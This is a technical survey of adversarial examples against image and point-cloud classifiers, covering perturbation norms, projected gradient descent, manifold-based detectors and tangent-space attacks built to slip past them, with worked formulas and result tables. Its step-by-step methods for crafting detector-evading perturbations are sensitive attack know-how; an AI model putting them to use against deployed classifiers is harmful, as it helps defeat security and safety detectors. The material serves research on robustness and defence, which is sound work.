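# Adversarial perturbations that stay on the data manifold or change few coordinates

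## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and the meaning of stealth

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a photograph that a standard image classifier labels as a robin with 98 per cent confidence. After a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the classifier gives a wrong label, while a person still sees the same robin. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces such examples back to work on spam filters in 2004 and on deep image classifiers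 in 2013.

People make adversarial examples to attack a model or to test how easily it makes errors. An attacker often also needs the change to go unnoticed, and keeping it small is not always enough. Researchers found in 2017 that software can detect many perturbations too faint for people to see. One common explanation is that the perturbation pushes the input away from the region where real data lie. If so, an attacker might do better to keep the input inside that region or to leave most of the input unchanged.

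*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. C(x) is the label the classifier assigns to an input x, and C\*(x) is the correct label. An untargeted adversarial example is an input x′ close to x with C(x′) ≠ C\*(x). A targeted one is an input x′ close to x with C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors.

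### Measuring a perturbation

"Close" needs a measure. Write the perturbation as a list of numbers v = (v₁, …, vₙ), one for each coordinate of the input. In a grey image each coordinate is the brightness of one pixel. For p of 1 or more, the p-norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the lp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest single change, the l-infinity norm. The l0 norm is the number of coordinates that differ. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same. The table compares two four-coordinate perturbations, v and w, of the same l2 length.

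| Norm | What it measures | v = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | w = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of coordinates changed | 2 | 4 |
| l1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| l2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The perturbation v is the smaller of the two under the l0 and l1 norms but the larger under l-infinity. These measures can differ greatly in practice. Carlini and Wagner fooled a large image classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This is the smallest possible l-infinity change in an 8-bit image, but it can alter every pixel. They also warned that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

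In colour images, the l0 norm depends on whether one counts pixels or separate colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, and counting the values separately can give a total up to three times as high. The l0 norm also has no useful gradient, because it changes only in whole numbers. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this is why Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack is much more complicated than their l2 attack.

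### How an attacker finds one

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the default test of robustness. PGD needs a loss, which is a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the true label. It also needs an allowed set, which here is every input within l-infinity distance ε of the original. The attacker then proceeds as follows.

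1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every coordinate, to get a starting point inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for each coordinate, whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back: where a coordinate has strayed more than ε from its original value, reset it to the limit.
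5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the attack fails, restart from another random point.

Each step replaces x with Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))), where Π is the projection, θ is the model's parameters and y is the true label. In *Torchattacks* (2020), a widely available software library, the user has little to choose beyond ε, α, the number of steps and whether to start at random.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would find examples with much higher loss. For stealth, it matters more that Step 3 moves nearly every coordinate, so the l0 norm of the perturbation is close to its maximum, and that the allowed set is a box around the original input, drawn without regard to where real data lie.

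PGD as described is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be confidence scores or just a label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the results to the target in the hope that they fool it too. Attacks usually lose some strength when transferred. Mądry and colleagues hardened a network by training it on PGD examples. It correctly classified 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes) under their strongest white-box attacks, and more than 64 per cent under black-box and transfer attacks.

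### The sheet in the room

A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, the format used in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like static. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, gives 10 or 50 dimensions as illustrative figures for MNIST.

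If the input space is a room, the real images are points on a gently curved sheet of paper hanging in it. A stiff card held flat against the sheet at one point represents the tangent space there. A short step along the card stays on the sheet to first order, meaning that the gap between card and sheet shrinks with the square of the step, so halving the step cuts the gap to a quarter. The normal direction is at right angles to the card, and a step that way leaves the sheet immediately.

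The picture understates the proportion of directions that are normal to the manifold. A surface in a room has two tangent directions and one normal direction, but a 50-dimensional manifold in the 784-dimensional MNIST space would have 50 tangent directions and 734 normal ones. On average, only about 6 per cent (50 ÷ 784) of the squared length of a random step would then lie in the tangent space.

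Researchers have only samples from the true manifold of natural images, so they judge whether an input is on or off the manifold using a learned approximation. Two approximations can give different results for the same input.

### Why adversarial inputs should lie off the manifold

Earlier work had shown that moving carefully along the manifold of images can change what an image truly depicts. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned that an adversarial perturbation must push the image off the manifold, because it makes no meaningful change. This doesn't follow, because moving along the manifold can turn a 3 into an 8 but can also just make the 3 thicker or more slanted, which leaves the label the same. Feinman and colleagues presented the idea as an intuition and built their detector on it as an assumption.

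Tanay and Griffin proposed a geometric argument in 2016, that the classifier's decision boundary may pass close to the data manifold at a slight tilt. Suppose that all real images lie on the floor of a room, with cats on the left and dogs on the right, and that the boundary is a large board resting on the line between them. Because the training images are all on the floor, they determine where the board meets the floor but not the angle at which it leans. If the board leans over the cats at 3 degrees to the floor, a cat ten units from the line has to travel ten units along the floor to cross the boundary, but only about half a unit straight up (10 × tan 3° ≈ 0.52). A search for the smallest perturbation will therefore move the cat up, off the floor. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tanay and Griffin thought such a tilt most likely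 along directions in which the data vary little.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, accepted the general picture but made an exception for images near decision boundaries that cross the manifold. Such an image can have a natural-looking neighbour with a different predicted label. They regarded these on-manifold attacks as unavoidable, because every classifier makes some errors on natural images. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier conjectured that the manifold is full of small "pockets" of adversarial inputs, so improbable that test sets almost never contain one. This is harder to reconcile with the off-manifold view. If the pockets are part of the manifold, distance from it will not reveal them.

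The expectation that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold is still in use. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that link images with text, relies on a proof that adversarial inputs lose tangent components and gain normal ones in the model's internal representation. The proof assumes that clean representations lie near a manifold. In a measurement on one such model, adversarial inputs had more of their energy in directions that clean data rarely use, which is consistent with the proof.

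### How the detectors work

A detector flags inputs as adversarial or abnormal by computing a score for each one and comparing it with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms on clean inputs. The basic designs date from 2017.

Feinman and colleagues estimated density in feature space. The features φ(x) of an input are the values in the network's last hidden layer, where the classes should be easier to separate than in raw pixels. If the network labels an input "dog", the detector adds up exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²) over all training images xᵢ of dogs, where σ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance. A low total means that the input is far from the known dogs despite its label. This works badly when the attack moves the input very close to the dogs' part of the manifold, so Feinman and colleagues also ran the network 50 times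 with randomly chosen units switched off and used the variation in its outputs as a second score.

The two scores fail in different cases. On CIFAR-10, an attack that stopped as soon as the label flipped raised the variation for 83 per cent of images. An attack that continued well past the decision boundary raised it for only 4 per cent, presumably because the network had become confident in the wrong answer, but lowered the density for nearly 99 per cent. A simple classifier combining both scores separated adversarial images from normal and noisy ones well on three datasets, though the attacks were not designed to evade it.

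Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, detected adversarial examples by reconstruction error, the difference between an autoencoder's input and its output. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on normal images, so the code could represent the ways normal images vary and little else. Given a digit with a faint adversarial pattern, the autoencoder should return the digit without the pattern, so the reconstruction error reveals the pattern. Geometrically, the autoencoder moves an off-manifold input back onto the manifold, and the detector measures how far it moved. *Security Matters* cautions that an input with a low reconstruction error is not necessarily close to the manifold, because an autoencoder may happen to copy some abnormal inputs well.

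Metzen and colleagues built a detector that assumes nothing about manifolds. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked every image in its training set, froze the classifier, and attached a small subnetwork to one of its intermediate layers. They trained this subnetwork to tell the attacked images from the originals. It detected perturbations that people could hardly see, and it also worked on attacks that were similar to the one it was trained on, or weaker. Feinman and colleagues objected that such a detector learns from a sample of attacks, and that nobody knows how much of the full range of attacks the sample covers. The detector's success is also weak evidence that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, since a trained network can exploit any regularity that an attack leaves behind.

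In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019) mapped a network's internal features into two or three dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and estimated density there. They took their results as support for the manifold hypothesis. But a map fitted to natural images alone could not separate adversarial inputs from natural ones. The separation appeared only when they fitted the map to both. This would be expected if the differences lie in directions along which natural data barely vary, because a map fitted to natural data need not preserve those directions. A detector may therefore need more than a compact description of natural data.

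These designs have since spread beyond images. *NetDiffuser* (2026), a study of attacks on network intrusion detection, adapts the detector of Feinman and colleagues to traffic records. It tests this detector alongside MANDA, which was built for such records and checks for inconsistency between the manifold and the classifier's prediction. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a newer kind of detector that attacks each incoming input and measures how large a perturbation it needs to change the prediction, since an input that is already adversarial tends to be close to a decision boundary. The paper notes that all such empirical detectors remain vulnerable to adaptive attackers, who know the detector and optimise against it.

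### Unnoticed by whom?

Researchers use "stealthy", "imperceptible" and "undetectable" almost interchangeably, although the words cover at least three different properties.

An input can go unnoticed by an automatic detector, which flags inputs whose scores cross a threshold. How often inputs evade the detector means little without its false alarm rate. Malinin and Gales pointed out that earlier studies had measured attack success and detection separately, whereas an attack on a system with a detector succeeds only if it both changes the prediction and evades the detector. They called the share of attacks that do both the joint success rate. If an attack fools the classifier on 90 out of 100 images and the detector flags 60 of those 90, the ordinary success rate is 90 per cent and the joint success rate is 30 per cent.

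An input can go unnoticed by a person in two senses. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish a perturbation that a person could not find even with the original for comparison from an input that merely looks like a real one. People outside a laboratory seldom have the original, and sometimes they do not mind the change. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a boxing match and has to get past a copyright filter. The viewers want him to succeed, so they will tolerate obvious cropping. Vassilev and colleagues cite similar evidence from the field, a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

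Finally, an input can be plausible as a record in its domain. People don't judge by eye whether a row of network statistics looks natural, but its values can contradict each other. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives debt-to-income ratios in credit scoring as an example. An applicant might have a monthly income of 4,000, debt payments of 1,600 and a recorded ratio of 0.40. An attacker who lowers only the ratio, to 0.30, changes one coordinate out of three, but dividing payments by income reveals the tampering. Lowering the payments to 1,200 as well changes two coordinates and keeps the record consistent. The consistent records form a surface in three-dimensional space, on which the ratio equals payments divided by income, and the one-coordinate change leaves that surface. With software, a perturbed description of a program is also useless unless a working program matches it.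 *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) treats this as a problem of translating between the "feature space" in which the attacker computes and the "problem space" of real files.

Either of these properties can occur without the other. Metzen and colleagues detected perturbations that were nearly invisible to people, while the pirate's cropped video may pass the filter even though the change is obvious to every viewer.

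### Three routes to stealth

Some attackers and testers keep the perturbation on the data manifold so that a detector that measures distance from the manifold can't detect it. This limits the directions in which they can move the input. In the leaning board example, they can't take the half-unit route off the manifold and have to move ten units along it.

Sparse attacks limit or minimise the l0 norm of the perturbation, so most of the input stays unchanged. This suits settings where altering each field or pixel takes effort or risks drawing attention. However, the few changes usually have to be larger, and even a single changed coordinate can stand out, as in the credit record.

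The rival view is that both restrictions are stand-ins for the attacker's real aim, which is to evade detection. An attacker can pursue that aim directly by including the detector's score in the objective that PGD optimises and using whatever perturbation passes. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which a defender can learn to recognise from samples. Once the attack depends on the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Papers that propose new detectors now often include such attacks, as *GraphRectify* (2026) does.

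Researchers disagree about whether the manifold still constrains this kind of attacker. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports complete evasion of detectors based on feature distance without reducing attack success. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026), which studies models that predict future video frames before acting, concludes that an attacker who stays on the manifold to avoid detection can no longer corrupt the predictions.

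## Moving along the tangent space of the data

Some detectors score an input by its distance from the data manifold, as MagNet roughly does with its reconstruction error. For a small perturbation, this score depends almost entirely on the length of the component normal to the manifold. An attacker who removes this component from every step can make the tangent component as large as needed to cause a misclassification while barely changing the score.

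This attacker needs the classifier's gradient and a sample of similar data to estimate the tangent space, but does not need to know the detector's design or threshold. The same example should also pass every other detector of this kind, including any the defender installs later. An attacker who has optimised against one particular detector may have to start again when the defender replaces it.

The argument assumes that the detector measures distance from the whole manifold, and some detectors don't. The density detector of Feinman and colleagues compares an input only with training images of the predicted class, so it can flag even a natural picture of a cat if the network labels it "dog". The attacker's estimate of the tangent space also has to match the surface that the detector uses, and getting a good estimate takes most of the effort.

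### Estimating the tangent space

The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The attacker takes the m nearest neighbours q₁, …, qₘ of the input x in some data set and forms the matrix

C = Σ (qᵢ − x)(qᵢ − x)ᵀ,

where ᵀ marks a transpose. If the manifold has k dimensions, the k eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues span the estimated tangent space. This works because neighbours within a radius r spread out over a distance of about r along the manifold, while their deviation from the tangent space shrinks with r².

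The neighbourhood therefore has to be small, but it must contain at least k points and be wide enough for the spread along the manifold to exceed the noise. For a 50-dimensional manifold the attacker needs at least 50 neighbours, and in a real image collection few of them may be close. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) tested PCA with 20, 40 or 60 neighbours on points scattered around a circle. PCA found the tangent direction where the points were clean and lost it where they were noisy. The problem was worse when the same circle lay in four dimensions instead of two. *Persistent Classification* (2024) takes a cruder approach for images of digits, using one set of component vectors for the entire data set. This avoids the search for neighbours but replaces the curved manifold with a single flat one.

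Another method uses a decoder, a network D that turns a short code z of k numbers into a full input. The Jacobian J of the decoder is a table of derivatives with one row for each input coordinate and one column for each code number. For a small change δ in the code,

D(z + δ) ≈ D(z) + Jδ,

so each column of J is a direction in which the decoder's output can move, and together the columns span the tangent space of the surface that the decoder produces. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, estimated these columns from small finite changes. They encoded an image, varied one code number at a time, decoded several variants, and took the first principal component of the variants as the tangent vector for that number. They used the result to select training examples, but an attacker could use it in the same way. One weakness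 is that these vectors belong to the decoder's reconstruction of the image, and the image itself may lie some way from that surface.

*On-manifold projected gradient descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2023 preprint, used diffusion maps. This method connects all data points in a weighted graph, where the weight between two points falls quickly with distance. It first divides each distance by the typical spacing of the data nearby, so that sparse regions stay connected. The leading eigenvectors of the normalised weight matrix are the smoothest functions on the data. For points spread around a circle, these are waves around the circle, starting with the longest.

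A technique called spectral exterior calculus uses these functions to compute vector fields, which assign a direction to every data point. It ranks the fields by smoothness over the whole data set, and the smoothest ones usually run along the manifold. On the noisy circle, the top-ranked field followed the circle through the section where PCA had failed, because the clean sections also helped determine the field. A k-dimensional manifold can require up to 2k fields. On a sphere, for example, every smooth tangent field vanishes somewhere, so two fields cannot span the tangent plane at every point. The method also needs densely sampled data, which makes it more limited than the decoder method.

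### Projecting the gradient

Whichever method the attacker uses, the result is a matrix J whose columns span the tangent space. Every tangent vector has the form Ju for some list u of k numbers. To find the tangent vector closest to the loss gradient g, the attacker minimises ‖g − Ju‖². At the minimum, the remainder g − Ju is at right angles to every column of J, so

Jᵀ(g − Ju) = 0, which gives u = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg.

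The projected gradient is therefore

Pg = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg.

The inverse exists as long as no column is a combination of the others. If the columns have unit length and are at right angles to each other, JᵀJ is the identity matrix. Writing U for such a matrix, the formula shortens to

Pg = UUᵀg.

Pg is also the steepest permitted direction. Along a unit tangent direction w, the loss rises at the rate g·w. The normal part of g is orthogonal to w, so this rate equals Pg·w, which is largest when w points along Pg.

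Suppose the data lie in the plane of the first two axes and g = (0.3, 0.4, 1.2). The columns of U are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so Uᵀg = (0.3, 0.4) and Pg = (0.3, 0.4, 0). The full gradient has length √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3, and the projected gradient has length √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A step of length 1 along g would raise the loss by about 1.3 but end 0.92 away from the plane (1.2 ÷ 1.3). A step of the same length along Pg stays in the plane and raises the loss by about 0.5. An attacker who stays in the plane therefore has to move 2.6 times as far for the same increase in loss, assuming the loss keeps rising at the same rate.

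*Persistent Classification* uses a ratio of this kind, the length of the gradient over the length of its projection, to measure how well a gradient aligns with the data. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, use the inverse, which is 0.38 in the example. They studied attacks that reconstruct a model's private training data, and found that the loss gradients of ordinarily trained face classifiers aligned with the tangent space only slightly better than random vectors would. Yi and colleagues measured angles of 57 to 81 degrees between the perturbation and the tangent space in ordinary adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 67 degrees in the worked example.

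Peng and colleagues also point out that JJᵀg, without the inverse in the middle, lies in the tangent space but is not the orthogonal projection. An attacker who runs plain gradient steps on the code z moves the decoded input along JJᵀg. These steps favour directions in which the decoder responds strongly. If the first column of J were (2, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0), the first component of JJᵀg would be 1.2, while that of Pg would still be 0.3.

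To add the projection to PGD, the attacker estimates the tangent space at the current input xₜ, computes an orthonormal basis U for it, and replaces the gradient g with UUᵀg, rescaled to the step length α. Each step is then

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · UUᵀg / ‖UUᵀg‖),

where Π now shrinks the total perturbation to length ε in the l2 norm if it has become longer.

Besides adding the projection, this attack omits standard PGD's step of taking the sign of the gradient, because taking signs can move a projected gradient out of the tangent space. For example, if the tangent space is the line through the origin and (0.3, 0.4), a projected gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has signs (1, 1), which point 8 degrees away from the line. Clipping individual coordinates to an l-infinity limit can also move the perturbation off the line. Shrinking the whole perturbation towards the original input avoids this, at least where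 the manifold is flat.

Storing the matrix P can also be a problem, since it has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates. Yi and colleagues needed one such matrix for each of 50,000 training images, so they stored the two narrow factors J(JᵀJ)⁻¹ and J instead.

### Curvature

A tangent step stays on a curved manifold only to first order. If the starting point is the origin and the tangent direction is horizontal, a curve of curvature c has height about ct²/2 at a small horizontal distance t, so a tangent step of length t ends about ct²/2 from the curve.

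The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius. For a tangent step of length 1 from a circle of radius 10, the formula gives a gap of 0.1 × 1² ÷ 2 = 0.05 between the end of the step and the circle. By Pythagoras, the end of the step is √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.0499 from the centre, so the true gap is about 0.0499.

Smaller steps reduce the error if the attacker recomputes the tangent each time. Ten steps of length 0.1, each at right angles to the current radius, end √(100 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 10.005 from the centre. This cuts the gap to 0.005, a tenth of what it was, but requires ten gradient computations and ten tangent estimates. Ten short steps along the original tangent would not reduce the gap, because they add up to the single long step.

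Smaller steps do not correct a badly estimated tangent. If the estimate is tilted by 3 degrees, a step of length t drifts off the manifold by t × sin 3° ≈ 0.052t. Ten steps of length 0.1, all tilted the same way, together drift about as far as one step of length 1. On the circle of radius 10, this drift is about the same size as the curvature error of the long step, but it remains after the attacker removes the curvature error.

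*Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* (2024), which is about reconstructing data from measurements, proves a related result. If a reconstruction algorithm projects a sufficiently small gradient step onto a subspace close enough to the true tangent space, the step ends closer to the manifold than it would without the projection. The same applies to an attacker's step, but that step can still end far enough from the manifold for a detector to flag it.

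The attacker can instead return the input to the surface after each step. On the circle, this means rescaling the new point to distance 10 from the centre. With an autoencoder, the attacker encodes the input and then decodes it. Mahler and colleagues introduced a version for diffusion maps, the Nyström projection. It treats each pixel's brightness as a function on the data set, writes that function as a combination of the smoothest eigenfunctions, and evaluates the combination at the new input. For inputs far from the data, the result is close to the nearest point on the learned surface. They support this observation with experiments but do not prove it. If the result is still off the surface, the attacker can apply the projection again.

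An attacker could avoid computing tangent vectors by maximising the loss at R(x) instead of at x, where R sends any input to its nearest point on the learned surface. By the chain rule, the gradient passes back through R. At a point on the surface, the derivative of R is the projection P onto the tangent space, so the normal part of the gradient drops out. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* proposes, as future work, using the Nyström projection this way by adding it to the network as an extra first layer.

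Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, use a much looser version. They replace R with operations that only approximate it, such as resizing the image, reducing the number of brightness levels, or running a trained denoiser or a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise step by step). They aim to improve transfer between models. They argue that the decision boundaries of different models agree better near the manifold than away from it, so a perturbation with a large normal part relies on quirks of the substitute model. In their tests on 12 target models, the method improved the transfer of 10 existing attacks. This improvement is little evidence of stealth, because the perturbation itself has to satisfy only the usual size limit and the finished example need not lie on the manifold.

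### An attack on images of vehicles

Mahler and colleagues combined diffusion maps, tangent projection and the Nyström projection in one attack. They tested it on simulated photographs of vehicles that varied only in the camera's compass direction and downward angle, so the manifold was two-dimensional. They had an image for every degree of both angles, which made the manifold densely sampled and easy to check. The attack computed the gradient, projected it onto the two smoothest tangent vectors, took a step and returned the image to the manifold. It repeated this until the classifier erred, with no limit ε on the size of the perturbation. They kept the tangent vectors from the starting image throughout, because recomputing them made no appreciable difference once the Nyström projection had corrected each step.

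The projected gradient was several orders of magnitude shorter than the original and had to be multiplied by 106.38 to give a useful step. Geometry explains a large part of this shrinkage. A random vector in n dimensions keeps about √(k/n) of its length when projected onto k of them. The second experiment used images of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a random vector projected onto two tangent directions would keep about √(2 ÷ 49,152), or 0.6 per cent, of its length. The small projected gradient therefore does not by itself show that the classifier's gradient tends to point away from the manifold.

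In the first experiment, the classifier was trained on camera angles of 10 to 30 degrees, and the attack started at 30 degrees. By its fifth step, the attack had found a misclassified image at 39.36 degrees, an ordinary view of the vehicle from outside the training range. The classifier also failed on previously generated images from nearby angles, which confirmed the weakness at those angles.

In the second experiment, Mahler and colleagues kept the attack within the range of the training data and used a different classifier, which they had hardened by adversarial training. The attack moved an image of a luxury SUV until the classifier labelled it a box truck, and the misclassified images often contained a reflection on the side of the vehicle. The classifier made the same mistake on training images with this rare reflection, so the attack had found a real weakness, and its position on the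 manifold explained the error in terms a person can understand. Mahler and colleagues did not test the images against a detector. They also caution that, outside a simulator, images of a single class seldom vary continuously in a few known parameters, so the tools need further work before they suit real data.

### Point clouds, where the surface is known

For three-dimensional objects, the attacker can skip most of the work of estimating the tangent space. A point cloud is a set of points on an object's surface, such as a laser scanner records. The surface is two-dimensional, and the attacker can locate it from a triangle mesh or from neighbouring points. It is the surface of one object, not the manifold of all point clouds. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and keeping every point on the surface leaves 2,048 directions. Moving along these directions redistributes the points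 without changing the object's shape, so the true label stays the same. A point far from the surface is an outlier, which people can see and software can remove.

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, projected each perturbed point p back onto the triangle from which they had sampled it:

p − n(n · (p − t)),

where n is the unit normal of the triangle and t is one of its corners. Removing the single normal component in this way is equivalent to keeping the two tangent components with UUᵀ. If the projected point lay outside the triangle, they moved it to the edge. The resulting perturbations were the least perceptible of all the attacks they tried, but the success rate on PointNet, a standard classifier of point clouds, fell from 90.1 to 26.0 per cent. Allowing larger perturbations raised it to only 30 to 40 per cent.

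Some of the remaining successes probably came from ambiguous objects, because the 40 classes in the ModelNet-40 data set include pairs that even people confuse, such as chair and stool. Against PointNet++, a later version of the classifier, the projected attack succeeded 24.5 per cent of the time on all 40 classes, but only 4.6 per cent of the time on 16 clearly different ones.

In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (2019), the same three researchers allowed points to lie up to 0.05 from the surface, in clouds scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1. This small tolerance restored most of the attack's strength. It succeeded 89.8 per cent of the time on PointNet, 98.8 per cent on PointNet++ and 34.5 per cent on DGCNN.

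Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, did not use a mesh. For each point, they formed the matrix C from its nearest neighbours and took the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the normal. They rotated the coordinates so that the third axis lay along this normal, set the third component of the gradient to zero, took a small step and rotated back. They re-estimated the normals before each new step. The table compares the three attacks with ordinary gradient attacks on undefended classifiers, with results in per cent.

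| Restriction | Classifier | Ordinary attack | Restricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection onto the mesh | PointNet | 90.1 | 26.0 |
| Exact projection onto the mesh | PointNet++ | 96.4 | 24.5 |
| Mesh with a tolerance of 0.05 | PointNet | 96.9 | 89.8 |
| Mesh with a tolerance of 0.05 | PointNet++ | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Steps in the tangent plane | PointNet | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Steps in the tangent plane | DGCNN | 99.4 | 99.9 |
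| Steps in the tangent plane | CurveNet | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The studies used different step sizes and numbers of steps, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But much of the difference is probably because the exact projection confines each point to one small triangle, while the tangent-plane attack lets points move across the object and drift slightly off it. The tangent-plane attack also distorted the objects less than ordinary PGD did. On PointNet, its Chamfer distance (the average distance from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud) was 2.15 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 7.00 × 10⁻⁴ for PGD.

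Huang and colleagues also adapted the method for black-box attacks. They computed tangent directions on a substitute model and ranked the points by the length of the projected gradient. They then moved one point at a time, forwards or backwards, and kept each move that lowered the target model's confidence in the true label. The ranking transfers to the target model because different models depend on many of the same points. Two models shared on average 75.8 per cent of their top 30 per cent of points, compared with the 30 per cent expected by chance.

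On PointNet++, the tangent attack succeeded 95.8 per cent of the time with an average of 417 queries. SimBA, a black-box attack that tries coordinates in random order, reached 94.9 per cent with 684. On two other classifiers both attacks almost always succeeded, but the tangent attack needed 54 queries on one and 82 on the other, compared with 73 and 115 for SimBA. The restriction to the tangent space made the attack more efficient here because it narrowed the search to directions that affected the classification.

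The evidence on detection is mixed. A common defence deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. On PointNet with this defence, Huang and colleagues report 97.4 per cent success for their white-box attack and between 12.0 and 69.6 per cent for three earlier attacks. But in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations*, Liu, Yu and Su found no benefit. After outlier removal, their near-surface attack succeeded 46.9 per cent of the time on PointNet and 29.6 per cent on PointNet++, while an ordinary gradient attack with the same overall size limit but more steps achieved 46.6 and 30.5 per cent.

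One reason may be that the defence measures the spacing between points rather than their distance from the surface, so a point that slides along the surface into an empty area can still count as an outlier. The choice of comparison also matters, because earlier attacks on point clouds often penalise distance to keep the change small, and any clean-up can easily undo a small change. Huang and colleagues do not report how ordinary PGD with the same number and size of steps performs against the defence, so the tangent restriction may explain only part of the attack's success. Their black-box attack was also less consistent, succeeding 89.7 per cent of the time on PointNet but 49.2 per cent on another classifier, PAConv, where it needed an average of nearly 1,200 queries.

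Curvature causes problems here too, because at the edges and corners of an object the neighbouring points give a poor estimate of the normal, and a step in the tangent plane can leave the surface entirely. Huang and colleagues recommend taking more, smaller steps, which makes the attack take longer.

### Getting the dimension wrong

The surface of a solid object has two dimensions, but nobody knows the dimension of the manifold of natural images. The attacker still has to choose a dimension k, by setting the number of principal components, the length of the decoder's code or the number of vector fields.

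If k is too low, the estimate leaves out directions in which real data vary. In the worked example, if the attacker believes that the data lie only along the first axis, the projected gradient is (0.3, 0, 0), and a step of length 1 raises the loss by 0.3 instead of 0.5. The step remains on the manifold, so the attack becomes weaker without becoming easier to detect. But if the attacker returns the input to a learned surface with too few dimensions, this removes real detail along with the unwanted part of the perturbation, and alters even a clean input. The Nyström projection has a similar setting, the number of eigenfunctions. With 20 of them, Mahler and colleagues recovered a smooth circle from noisy points, but a number low enough to remove noise may also remove fine structure.

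If k is too high, the estimated tangent space includes normal directions, and the projection does not remove them. For example, if MNIST images lie on a 50-dimensional manifold in their 784-dimensional space and the attacker estimates 100 dimensions, including the 50 true ones, the other 50 come from the 734 normal directions. If the normal part of the gradient is spread evenly, the projection keeps about √(50 ÷ 734), or 26 per cent, of its length. With the worked example's tangent part of 0.5 and normal part of 1.2, the projection leaves the tangent part unchanged and reduces the normal part to 0.31. A step of length 1 then ends about 0.53 away from the manifold, compared with 0.92 without projection. Shorter steps do not help, because the error has the same cause as the tilted tangent.

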